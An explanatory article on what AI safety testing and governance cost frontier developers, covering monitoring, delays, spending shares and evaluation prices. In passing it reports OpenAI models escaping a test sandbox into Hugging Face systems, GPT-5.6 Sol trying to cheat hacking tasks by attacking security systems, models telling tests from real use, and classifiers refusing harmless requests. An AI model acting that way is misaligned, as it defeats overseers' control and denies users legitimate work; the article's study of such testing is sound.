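# Paying for AI safety testing and governance under competitive pressure

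## What do safety testing and governance consist of, and what do they use up?

Safety testing checks whether an artificial intelligence (AI) model has harmful abilities, tends to behave harmfully or has weak safeguards. Governance is the surrounding work of writing release rules, reviewing risks, documenting models, handling incidents and meeting legal duties. Both use the same resources as capability work, which is the research, training and engineering meant to make a model able to do more. The conflict over these resources is strongest at the frontier developers, the few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind that build models at or near the highest current capability and compete for the same customers.

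Testing and governance use four resources. Specialist staff design the tests and interpret the results. Running the model thousands of times takes compute, meaning chips and the hours they run. The work also takes calendar time, which delays the day the model goes on sale. Finally, it takes attention from people who could be building products, such as a training engineer who spends an afternoon explaining an odd test result, and few safety budgets would record that time.

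### One model, from training to release

This section follows OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released on 3 September 2026, because OpenAI published an unusual amount about the weeks before the release. Anthropic's reports fill some of the gaps.

Developers start testing before a model is finished, using "snapshots" saved during training. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested several snapshots and a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards and so shows the model's underlying abilities more clearly.

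With Astra, containment was the most noticeable use of resources at this stage. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that in July 2026, other OpenAI models being tested for hacking skill escaped their sandbox (an isolated test environment) and got into the systems of Hugging Face, a code-hosting firm. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company then paused reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward) on its latest models intended for deployment for two weeks while engineers hardened the test environments.

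OpenAI also extended its monitoring. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token (a word or piece of a word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators that use more compute. A serious alert pages the safety, security and research teams, who should pause the run unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI says monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the inference (running the model) being monitored. The company's total safety spending can't be worked out from this figure because, as The Next Web pointed out, OpenAI did not disclose what share of its compute it monitors.

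The next decision is whether the company's own staff may use the model. For the first time, Anthropic held a 24-hour alignment review, a check on whether the model behaves as intended, before opening an early Mythos Preview to wide internal use on 24 February 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that Astra models had to pass before internal use, followed by a period of restricted access. Such a wait costs little in salaries, but during it the company's engineers work without their best tool. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the median researcher was using more than $600 of coding-agent inference a day by mid-August.

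Dangerous-capability evaluations then test whether the model could do serious harm. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI's staff suspected contamination, meaning the training data might have included the answers, so they built a new set from 20 recently disclosed flaws. Human experts also led trials against a hardened browser and operating system.

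Biology testing takes even more people. Anthropic had experts compare Mythos Preview with specialists of varying skill. It also ran an uplift trial with biology PhD graduates to measure how much the model helps people with a harmful task. Extra chips do little to shorten such a trial, because it depends on recruiting and scheduling people.

Red-teaming, in which people or software try to make the model misbehave, overlaps with these tests and continues after them. OpenAI used automated attackers to write "jailbreaks", prompts meant to get round a model's refusals, and kept one attacker out of training to see whether Astra's resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks. In the harder version of the test, an attacker gets *n* attempts and the model passes only if it withstands all of them, so making the test stricter also uses more compute. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the cyber jailbreak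 tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The jailbreak tests in the card cover the model without the classifiers that screen requests and answers in the finished product, which need separate tests.

Organisations outside the developer do part of this work. OpenAI has supported outside tests of early model versions since GPT-4, and it planned for government agencies and safety organisations to test Astra. Anthropic still ran most evaluations of its September models, Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, in-house, according to their *System Card* (2026), though outside findings fed into the launch decision. External evaluators need a finished or nearly finished model, staff to support their access, and time to test the model before a release decision. Calendar time is therefore the resource they use most.

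The release review takes up senior people's attention. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company's policy linking capability levels to safeguards, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, leadership approves or rejects them, and a board committee oversees the decision. At Anthropic, specialists write up their findings, colleagues comment on them, and a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final decision.

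Developers publish the results in a system card, the safety report that accompanies a model. These cards have grown long. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, put one Anthropic card at 319 pages. The writing also continues after launch. OpenAI amended Astra's card on three dates in September, once to correct health-test scores after finding a misconfigured evaluation.

After release, the resources needed for safety grow with usage. OpenAI monitors all of Astra's deployed work that involves tools, which it says takes significant compute, and runs a rapid-response programme around the clock. The monitors also sometimes pause or stop customers' legitimate work.

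### What a two-week wait costs

Salaries and chip bills don't include opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative use of a resource. As an invented example, suppose a developer has a finished model that would bring in an extra $50 million a week. Holding it back for two weeks of testing would mean giving up $100 million.

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 60 people × 2 weeks × $20,000 | $2.4 million |
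| Compute | 2,000 chips × 336 hours × $3 | $2.0 million |
| Delayed revenue | 2 weeks × $50 million | $100 million |

The wait costs over twenty times as much as the testing. An extra $50 million a week is a reasonable assumption for a frontier developer. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* (2026) puts Anthropic's projected revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $10.9 billion, or about $840 million a week, so the example assumes a rise of about 6%.

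However, the actual loss is probably less than $100 million. Serving customers costs money, so at a 50% margin the forgone profit is $50 million, and some customers will wait and buy later. If the sales team needs those two weeks to prepare the launch anyway, the tests don't delay the release and the cost falls back to $4.4 million. But a customer who signs with a rival in the meantime may not return for years. The cost depends mostly on whether testing is the last thing holding up the release and on how close the rivals are.

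Developers say that safety work can make them fall behind competitors. In its share prospectus, quoted in techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company delayed the first version of Claude by roughly six months because it was unsure how safe the model was.

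Unlike time, compute can be put to another use. When OpenAI restricted work on Astra on 7 August, the chips (GPUs) allocated to Astra-class models in the training workloads that OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2% in a week. Allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply that Astra-class work had been using about a quarter of the chips and that total use fell by only around 2%. The restriction therefore cost OpenAI much less than the price of the chips it took away from Astra, and it slowed the company's research as a whole by less than the 59.2% fall suggests.

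### Costs that come once and costs that come back

The cost of building an evaluation suite, with its task sets, test environments and grading software, is largely fixed, whether the developer tests one model or ten. Running the suite, recruiting experts, reviewing the results and writing the card are recurring costs. If a suite costs *F* to build and serves *N* model versions, and each version costs *r* to test, the average cost per version is *F/N + r*. If *F* is $6 million and *r* is $1 million, the average is $2 million per version for a suite that lasts six versions and $4 million for one that lasts two.

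*N* can be small because tests stop being useful. OpenAI retired two of its older tests for prompt injection, the use of hostile instructions to take over a model, because recent models had saturated them, scoring so near the maximum that the tests could no longer distinguish between models. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview saturated many of its most objective evaluations, which left the company relying on noisy trends and its own staff's impressions. Models also increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) lists among the reasons reliable testing before release has become harder. A developer that wants realistic tests must keep rebuilding them, so part of *F* becomes a recurring cost.

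Developers can reduce the work of testing by reusing earlier assessments. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 refers back to the company's assessment of the earlier Claude Fable 5, since the new model was not more capable overall. Small updates therefore take less work to clear than large jumps, although any mistake in the earlier assessment carries over.

### Where safety work ends and capability work begins

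Much of this work counts as both safety and product spending. Training a model to follow instructions makes it more useful and more likely to respect a restriction. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment where they could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56% of tests and Astra in none, though Astra still solved some of the tasks legitimately. A customer buying a coding agent wants it to respect such limits about as much as a safety team does. Similarly, a test of how well a model finds software flaws measures a danger and gives product staff a score for a service they can offer to defenders.

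Some developers also argue that capability work helps safety. *The Checklist*, an essay from inside Anthropic, argues that the company's safety work depends largely on access to frontier technology, which makes staying near the frontier a safety priority. OpenAI similarly argues that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated safety researcher. This is partly right, since nobody can study how the strongest models behave without access to one. But by this reasoning, a developer could count almost any training run as safety spending. A company's safety share, the fraction of its staff, compute or money that goes to safety, therefore means little unless the company also publishes what it counted.

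### The alignment tax

Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for the performance, time or money that a developer gives up to make a model safer. OpenAI spends money on monitoring and lost time when it paused training. Anthropic's September release shows the loss of performance fairly directly, because Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable's stricter classifiers block some harmless requests. Vetted users of Mythos can make those requests in the domains where Anthropic has relaxed its safeguards.

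For companies building products on these models, the main burden of safety checks is often delay. tianpan.co's *The Alignment Tax* (2026), an engineer's blog post, describes teams that add filters and human review without measuring each layer separately, and notice the delay only when someone complains about slow responses. A 150-millisecond check is barely noticeable in one reply, but an agent that makes 20 model calls in sequence, with a check on each, takes three seconds longer.

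Spending more on safety need not raise the alignment tax. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) writes a firm's cost per unit of output as *a + b/n^β*, where *n* is the effective amount of safety training data, *b* is the accident cost that better training could remove, and *β* reflects how easily the AI model learns. The term *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model and already includes the alignment tax, so more data only reduces accidents. The analysis covers everyday errors, such as toxic replies or bad advice, but not catastrophic risks.

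Some results look like a negative tax. OpenAI found that Astra handled harmful requests more safely than its predecessors and refused fewer harmless ones. But general progress between models may account for much of the gain, so measuring the tax properly requires comparing the same model with and without the safety measure.

### Who can test what

Frontier developers can test nearly everything described above, because they control the training run, the snapshots, the unguarded versions and the model's internal activity. These developers also write most of the formal rules. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

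A smaller developer may train a modest model of its own or adapt an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download. Either way, it has the model's files and can run any test it can afford. But a trial with PhD biologists or a round-the-clock response team is a large fixed cost for a firm with few releases and modest sales, so such a firm will tend to rely on public tests. If it adapted another developer's model, it must also trust that developer's account of the training data and earlier testing.

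Deployers (organisations that use or sell services built on a model) often have only paid access to another company's system. Tsoy gives the example of a travel agency whose chatbot might offer unqualified legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agency can test for that, probably better than the model's maker, because it knows what its customers ask. But it cannot inspect the model's training, remove the maker's safeguards to see what the model does without them, or repeat the weapons and hacking evaluations.

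The agency has the system card for those matters, but cards vary in how much they explain. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that Astra's card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Their concerns included the benchmark for hallucinations, or invented facts. A travel agency worried about invented refund rules would have to write its own test for them.

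## How much do AI developers spend on safety?

No frontier developer appears to have published a full account of its safety spending. Anthropic came closest in September 2026, when it disclosed how much of its research compute went to safety work in one sample week. Otherwise, outsiders have to estimate the safety share from staff profiles, publications and company accounts. Their estimates range from about 2% to 12%, largely because they are shares of different totals.

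### Staff

A Bloomberg Opinion column from March 2026 reported one count of safety staff at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. The companies had declined to give the columnist staff numbers, so the London business-intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other online sources for people doing safety work. It found 373 people working on safety full time, about 3% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees. Of those 373, 119 worked at Anthropic.

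The count could be too high or too low. Glass.ai included people with generic titles such as "member of technical staff", participants in bug bounties (rewards for reporting flaws) and fellows on temporary contracts. Some of these people may do little safety work or may not be employees. But a search of public pages misses anyone whose profile doesn't mention safety.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic told the columnist that the estimates were too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic said that safety was part of all its key teams and that 119 "materially understates" the number of people whose job is to reduce risks from advanced AI. xAI didn't reply. The companies have an interest in a higher figure, but their complaint is plausible, since an engineer who spends a third of the week on evaluations would probably not show up in such a search. Even if Glass.ai missed half of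 the safety staff, the share would be under 7%.

The 11,000 employees also include salespeople, lawyers and scientists who don't work on frontier models. The columnist puts more than a third of them, about 4,000, at Google DeepMind, which does a good deal of research in fields such as biology. Safety staff would make up a larger share if the total counted only people who build frontier models.

The 119 people Glass.ai counted at Anthropic in March were probably more than 2% of its staff. Dividing by the headcount of about 5,300 that thezvi takes from the company's share prospectus, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, gives about 2%. But that headcount is from the end of September, and Anthropic grew very quickly in the six months between.

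### Publications

In *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, Finke (2026) measured research output instead. The study covers 59 posts on OpenAI's blog from 2016 to 2025, 86 on Anthropic's from 2021 to 2025, and 233 papers in Google DeepMind's index, which starts in 2023. Finke used one of Google's Gemini models to estimate from each title the probability that the work was about safety, capabilities or something else. Finke then rounded the safety probability to a yes or no and fitted a trend for each company.

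Anthropic's share of safety publications fell clearly over time, while OpenAI's rose. Google DeepMind's share rose slightly but was lower than those of the other two companies. Finke concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company rests mostly on its output from around 2023. The companies' confidence intervals overlap or nearly overlap, so the data provide little basis for ranking them.

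When Finke posted the study to an online forum, readers raised three objections:

- Anthropic publishes many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the study missed. This makes Anthropic's share too low, and if the company moved more of its posts there over the years, it could also explain part of the fall.
- Google DeepMind publishes a lot of science unrelated to its language models, which lowers its safety share without telling us anything about how it treats those models.
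- Developers rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. With that work missing from the total, the safety share looks too high at all three companies.

The third objection seems the most serious. Finke replied that successful capability research should still appear after a delay of perhaps six months, but the reader who raised the objection answered that frontier developers hardly ever share such research.

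Even a complete list of publications would be a poor measure of spending. The study counts every item equally, so a short post by two researchers counts as much as the announcement of a model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. Finke suggests weighting publications by the number of authors, which would help account for staff time but not compute. Finke also calls the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index a much better comparison of the companies. However, that index grades safety practices, and a company's grade need not reflect how much it spent.

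### Company accounts

The accounts that AI developers publish, or that journalists obtain, don't list safety spending separately. The research group Epoch AI collected spending figures for Anthropic and for two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, which had to publish detailed accounts when they went public in January 2026.

| Spending, in millions of dollars | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January–September 2025 | Z.ai, January–June 2025 |
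|---|---|---|---|
| Compute for research and development | 4,100 | 142 | 183 |
| Compute for serving customers | 2,700 | 38 | 9 |
| Staff | 2,900 (includes other costs) | 48 | 72 |
| Other | – | 86 | 48 |
| Total | 9,700 | 314 | 312 |

Safety spending is probably spread across all of these rows. Safety researchers' salaries belong under staff, and the chips that run evaluations before release belong under research compute. Classifiers that screen customers' requests would fall under serving, and fees to external evaluators would fall under other costs.

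The totals are also uncertain. Epoch AI based its Anthropic figures on press reports of the company's projections. Anthropic's draft prospectus later listed operating expenses of $12.65 billion for 2025, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* (2026). Epoch AI's total was almost a quarter too low. Anthropic did not disclose in the draft how much it had spent on safety research. It told investors that the returns on safety research were unclear and that this work competes with model development for compute, money and skilled researchers.

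Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and that only 9.6% of it went to the final training runs of the models it released. The share was 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data, unreleased models and other research. A safety budget therefore looks much larger when compared with the cost of final training runs than with all research compute. If OpenAI had spent a hypothetical $100 million of its 2024 research compute on safety, that would have been about 20% of the cost of its final training runs but only 2% of its research compute.

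Outsiders know less about OpenAI's current spending. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, based on documents OpenAI gave its shareholders. With revenue of $5.7 billion, that implies costs of about $15 billion for the quarter. OpenAI has filed confidentially to sell shares, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, has said the sale won't happen this year, so a public prospectus may not appear soon.

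Estimates of chip use don't show how much developers spend on safety either. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI, but it gives each company one combined total for research, training and inference.

### Anthropic's sample week

Anthropic disclosed that about 6% of the compute it used for AI research in a sample week in July went to safety, and that the share was 12% for research that AI itself carried out, according to Soni's Reuters article *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (2026). Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) gives the week as 13 to 20 July and lists alignment, interpretability (the study of what goes on inside a model) and evaluations as examples of what Anthropic counted as safety.

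If the total includes the AI-run research, the safety share of the remaining compute must be below 6%. Large training runs may explain this, since they use a huge number of chips and would count as capability work.

Anthropic called its figures conservative because it classified compute as capability work when it helped safety and capability equally. It also pointed out that safety research usually needs less compute than training a large frontier model. A team of interpretability researchers may cost a lot in salaries but use little compute, so the compute share probably understates the share of the company's effort that goes to safety.

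A single week is a small sample, though. A big evaluation campaign before a release could raise the share, as could a gap between training runs. Anthropic also chose the week and did the classification itself. Anthropic said in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) that it planned to give outside evaluators enough internal access to monitor such figures. Soni reports that Anthropic will publish the measures regularly, which should show fairly soon whether the July week was typical.

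OpenAI has published nothing equivalent. Its figure of roughly 20% for monitoring is the monitors' compute relative to that of the inference they monitor, and is unrelated to the company's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its compute to safety research. Monitoring a tenth of OpenAI's inference would add 2% to its inference compute, and monitoring half would add 10%. The Next Web reports that, besides Astra, the monitoring covers all training and evaluations with tools for models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above, which could well be a large part of the company's research. A spokesperson said OpenAI would not pass the cost on to customers.

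### The same spending with different denominators

According to its public prospectus, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and internal use. Applied to that amount, the 6% comes to about $356 million.

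The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million for the same six months. Adding the two gives Anthropic's operating costs, about $17 billion.

| What is counted as safety | What it is divided by | Safety share |
|---|---|---|
| 373 staff at four companies | More than 11,000 employees | About 3% |
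| Anthropic's safety compute in AI-run research | All compute for AI-run research | 12% |
| Anthropic's safety compute | Its compute for AI research | 6% |
| The same, at about $356 million | All its compute, $8.95 billion | 4% |
| The same, at about $356 million | All its operating costs, $17 billion | 2% |

The last two rows are rough estimates. They apply data from one week in July to the six months before it, and they assume that an hour of safety compute costs as much as any other hour of compute. The $5.93 billion also includes internal use of Claude that may have nothing to do with AI research, which would make the $356 million too high. However, Tom's Hardware presents the $5.93 billion as a minimum, so the $356 million could instead be too low.

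These rows also leave out salaries. Assuming each of the 119 people in the Glass.ai count costs $20,000 a week, they would add about $62 million over six months and bring the share of total costs to about 2.5%. With three times as many people, the share would be a little over 3%. The safeguards that run on customers' requests would add more, but Anthropic has not said how much they cost. The best guess for Anthropic therefore seems to be a low single-digit percentage of total costs, or perhaps more if the safeguards are expensive. There isn't enough information to make a similar guess for OpenAI or Google DeepMind.

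Shares also don't show how fast total spending is growing. According to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* (2026), Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, and its compute spending is growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, if a safety team's compute budget doubled every year, its share of the total would still halve every year.

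The share can also rise without any extra safety work. Suppose a developer uses 100 units of research compute, 6 of them for safety, and then halves its capability work. Safety now gets 6 of 53 units, or 11%. Anthropic expects its numbers to shift if developers agree to slow down together. A slower pace may well be good for safety, but the higher percentage wouldn't mean that the company had run more tests.

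These measures also leave out the cost of delaying work for safety reasons. OpenAI put its largest planned training run on hold in August, according to The Next Web, and that may have been one of its most expensive safety decisions this year.

### Deciding what counts as safety

A more reliable figure would need a common definition and someone to check it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how this could work for compute. Each company would log every workload in chip-hours, with details such as who started it and what code and data it used. A mix of AI classifiers and people would then sort the workloads into categories:

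- serving customers
- safeguard classifiers
- research that improves capabilities
- research with minimal effect on capabilities
- idle chips

The company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with descriptions of randomly chosen projects it had not counted as capability work. A third-party auditor would verify the result.

Dean and Larsen designed this scheme to verify a slowdown, so they count any work that improves capabilities as capability work, even if it also helps safety. Anthropic's rule, as Soni describes it, counts work as capability work when it helps both equally. A project that mainly served safety but also made the model somewhat more capable could count as safety under Anthropic's rule and as capability work under Dean and Larsen's. Anthropic's 6% would therefore probably shrink under the stricter definition.

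Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, accept that the boundary around capability work is too fuzzy for perfect classification. They would rather label harmless work as capability work than miss real capability work, and they treat activities that need little compute as negligible. Both choices make sense for limiting the pace of development, but the definition can't simply be reused to measure safety spending, because it would exclude ambiguous projects from the safety total and ignore the low-compute research that safety teams often do.

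Once a company's reputation or legal position depends on the split between safety and capability work, its staff also have reason to describe projects in whichever way looks better. Dean and Larsen note that this can happen without deliberate deception. They think stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to mislead auditors. If they mean 6% of a company's total compute, auditors could detect a large cut in capability work. But that error is larger than Anthropic's entire estimated safety share, so auditors could not tell whether a company had doubled or halved its safety compute.

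### Money outside the companies

Governments and charities also pay for safety research, on a much smaller scale than the companies' own budgets. The UK's AI Security Institute leads the Alignment Project, a fund for alignment research. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* (2026) put the fund at over £27 million in February, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries, an average of around £450,000 each if they received the whole sum, and less if the institute kept some for the second round it planned for the summer. Researchers also get access to compute and mentoring from the institute's scientists.

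The other backers include Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, the charity Schmidt Sciences, and public bodies in Canada and Australia. Some of this money is therefore company safety spending, so adding the fund to the developers' own totals would count that part twice.

At roughly $35 million, the whole fund is about a tenth of the estimate for Anthropic's safety compute in the first half of 2026. At the rate Anthropic spent on all compute in the third quarter, the fund would have lasted about eight hours. OpenAI contributed about $7 million, roughly what it spent in an hour in the first quarter. These comparisons understate a little what the fund can do, because much alignment research needs people more than chips, and £450,000 can pay a small academic team for a year or two. But that sum would cover little of the cost of repeating the team's experiments on models the size of Astra.

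## What does it cost to test a model?

Running a model through an automated test is cheap by the standards of frontier developers. One pass through a demanding test usually costs between a few dollars and $10,000, a negligible sum for a company spending $10 billion a quarter on compute. Costs rise steeply when testers need experts' time or a completely new test, and most steeply when a developer wants evidence that a harmful behaviour is very rare.

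### Automated tests

The simplest automated tests are question-and-answer benchmarks. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) cites published prices for HELM, a 2022 suite that covers 42 kinds of task. Running it on one commercial model cost between $85 and $10,926. Researchers later cut HELM's compute by a factor of 100 to 200 and still ranked the models in nearly the same order. Such cuts help less with safety testing, because a much shorter test will probably miss a behaviour that appears in one answer in a thousand.

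Agents, which use tools to work through a task in many steps, cost more to test. For *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) made 21,730 attempts with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000, or a little under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) puts the median cost of testing one agent on eight of the leaderboard's benchmarks at roughly $800.

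Costs vary widely around these averages. The cheapest run through a set of 102 science tasks cost 19 cents, according to Hugging Face, while the most expensive run through GAIA, a test of general research skills, cost $2,829. Some of the difference comes from the model's price per token, and most of the rest comes from the scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and runs it step by step. On a web-browsing benchmark, one combination of model and scaffold cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) adds that inconsistent cost accounting distorts comparisons between agents, so published prices are best treated as rough estimates.

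The most expensive automated tests require an agent to do research. PaperBench, which has agents replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch, costs about $9,500 per agent, including about $1,300 for another model to grade the work.

### The price of a simulated cyberattack

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) published a more recent price on 1 December 2026, after testing OpenAI's models on Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network on which people or models practise attacks). Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. The older GPT-6 Astra's median run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 of its runs,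 and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed. At the median prices, those 23 runs cost about $6,700.

The $168 covers the model's tokens but not the cost of building the range. AISI spent five months building it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The American security company SpecterOps helped, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. If five people worked on the range for all five months at an assumed $12,000 a month each, the labour cost $300,000, about as much as 1,800 median runs. Spread over the 23 successful runs, that would add about $13,000 to each.

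The figure also excludes the cost of the staff who connected the models, watched the runs, read the logs and wrote the report. Some of that work will recur. A router misconfiguration let the models reach protected parts of the network sooner than AISI intended, and the institute plans to correct it in the next version.

A more realistic test would also cost more per run. Zero Energy had automated protection on its computers but no security team responding to the attack. Paying two defenders an assumed $100 an hour each for the length of a median run would add about $3,100, or 18 times the cost of the model.

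### Tests that need people

Evaluators often pay experts to attempt the same tasks as the model, because a score is easier to interpret next to a human baseline. The nonprofit evaluator METR uses such baselines to rate a model by how long a task it can complete, measured in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) describes how METR collected the baselines for its main set of tasks. METR recorded the experts' screens and audio so that reviewers could catch cheating, and paid bonuses for finishing and for beating other people's times. About 460 attempts produced 286 usable successes.

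In a podcast interview, AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR researcher David Rein estimated from memory that the baselines cost at least tens of thousands of dollars, and possibly in the low hundreds of thousands. At $100,000, each usable success would have cost about $350. Rein added that creating the tasks was more expensive and difficult than collecting the baselines.

Public prices for expert red-teaming, studies with human participants and external assessments are scarce, so anyone planning a budget has to start from hours and pay. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reports that the institute's experts needed minutes to find a universal (general-purpose) jailbreak in one generation of models and several hours in the next, a roughly 40-fold increase. If the first search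 took ten minutes at $150 an hour, it would have cost $25, and the later one $1,000. Stronger safeguards make red-teaming more expensive, and a team that finds nothing in a day can't tell whether a second day would have been enough.

In an uplift trial, or misuse study, one group attempts a harmless stand-in for a dangerous task with the model's help and another group attempts it without. The number of participants depends on how small an effect the developer wants to detect. Suppose 20% of people succeed without the model. The study needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 40% by the usual statistical standard. At $800 each for two days' work, the 160 participants cost $128,000. Detecting a rise to 30% takes about 290 people per group and $464,000. Recruiting, supervision and laboratory space are extra.

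An external assessment adds the cost of the evaluator's staff. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that a standard measurement takes at least one to two weeks. With four staff at an assumed $5,000 a week each, two weeks of work costs $40,000, excluding model usage. More money would not necessarily buy an assessment at short notice, since METR has limited capacity and sometimes skips major releases.

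| Test | What the price covers | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Question-and-answer suite (HELM) | One commercial model | $85–$10,926 |
| Research assistant tasks (GAIA) | One agent, all tasks | $7.80–$2,829 |
| Replicating papers (PaperBench) | One agent, 20 papers | About $9,500 |
| Cyber range (Zero Energy) | One median run of GPT-6.2 Astra | $168 |
| Human baselines | METR's main set of tasks | Tens to low hundreds of thousands of dollars |
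| Expert jailbreak search | About seven hours of one expert | $1,000, with assumed pay |
| Misuse study | Pay for 160 participants | $128,000, with assumed pay |
| External assessment | Four staff for two weeks | $40,000, with assumed pay |

### Why ruling out rare failures is expensive

A developer usually wants to know how often a model misbehaves, and a few clean runs provide little evidence about that. If the model misbehaves with probability *p* in each run, and the runs are independent and representative of real use, the chance of seeing no misbehaviour in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Testers find the 95% upper confidence limit on *p* by setting this chance to 5%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the limit is *p* ≈ 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three.

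Thirty clean runs at $168 each cost $5,040 and rule out only failure rates above about 10%. To rule out rates above 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean runs, which cost about $5 million. Even that rate may be too high for a popular product, because it would mean 100 failures a day if customers start a million agent tasks a day.

| Type of run | Price per run | To rule out 10% | To rule out 1% | To rule out 0.01% |
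|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short chat reply (assumed price) | $0.01 | $0.30 | $3 | $300 |
| Average run on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard | $1.84 | $55 | $552 | $55,200 |
| Median run of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy | $168 | $5,040 | $50,400 | $5.04 million |

These costs assume that no run fails. If one of the first 30 runs fails, the upper bound rises from about 10% to about 15%, and the developer needs 46 runs in total, with no further failures, to bring it back to 10%.

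Showing that a model can do something dangerous is much cheaper than showing that it can't, so a small budget can pay for a convincing warning but not for equally convincing reassurance. One successful attack proves the ability. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on that range, which puts its success rate there above about 78%, with the same 95% confidence.

The assumption that runs are independent matters a great deal, because in practice an agent tends to get the same tasks right or wrong each time. Hugging Face reports that agents on one customer-service benchmark succeeded in 60% of single runs but got only 25% of tasks right eight times in a row. If the runs had been independent and the tasks equally difficult, the second figure would have been under 2%. METR found a similar pattern with GPT-5 on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always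 succeeded on about a third of them, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

We learn much less from running one task thirty times than from running thirty tasks once each. But new tasks cost far more than repeat runs, since someone has to write and check them. Even so, running everything on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard eight times would raise the bill from $40,000 to about $320,000.

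### Longer tasks and newer models

AISI's *More compute, more capability* finds that for every tenfold increase in the time a task takes people, an agent needs about five to ten times as many tokens. No model completed The Last Ones, an earlier AISI range that would take a human expert about 20 hours, until AISI allowed at least 30 million tokens.

A tester who sets a low token limit saves money but may conclude that a dangerous model is harmless. When AISI raised the limit on its shorter hacking tasks from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens, the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time rose from roughly 2 hours to 14. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run on Zero Energy cost about $2.30 per million tokens. At that rate, the higher limit raises the maximum cost of an attempt from about $6 to $115. One of AISI's analyses used 78 tasks, and the maximum cost of attempting each of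 them once would rise from about $450 to $9,000. The extra spending seems well worth it for a model whose hacking ability could decide whether the developer releases it.

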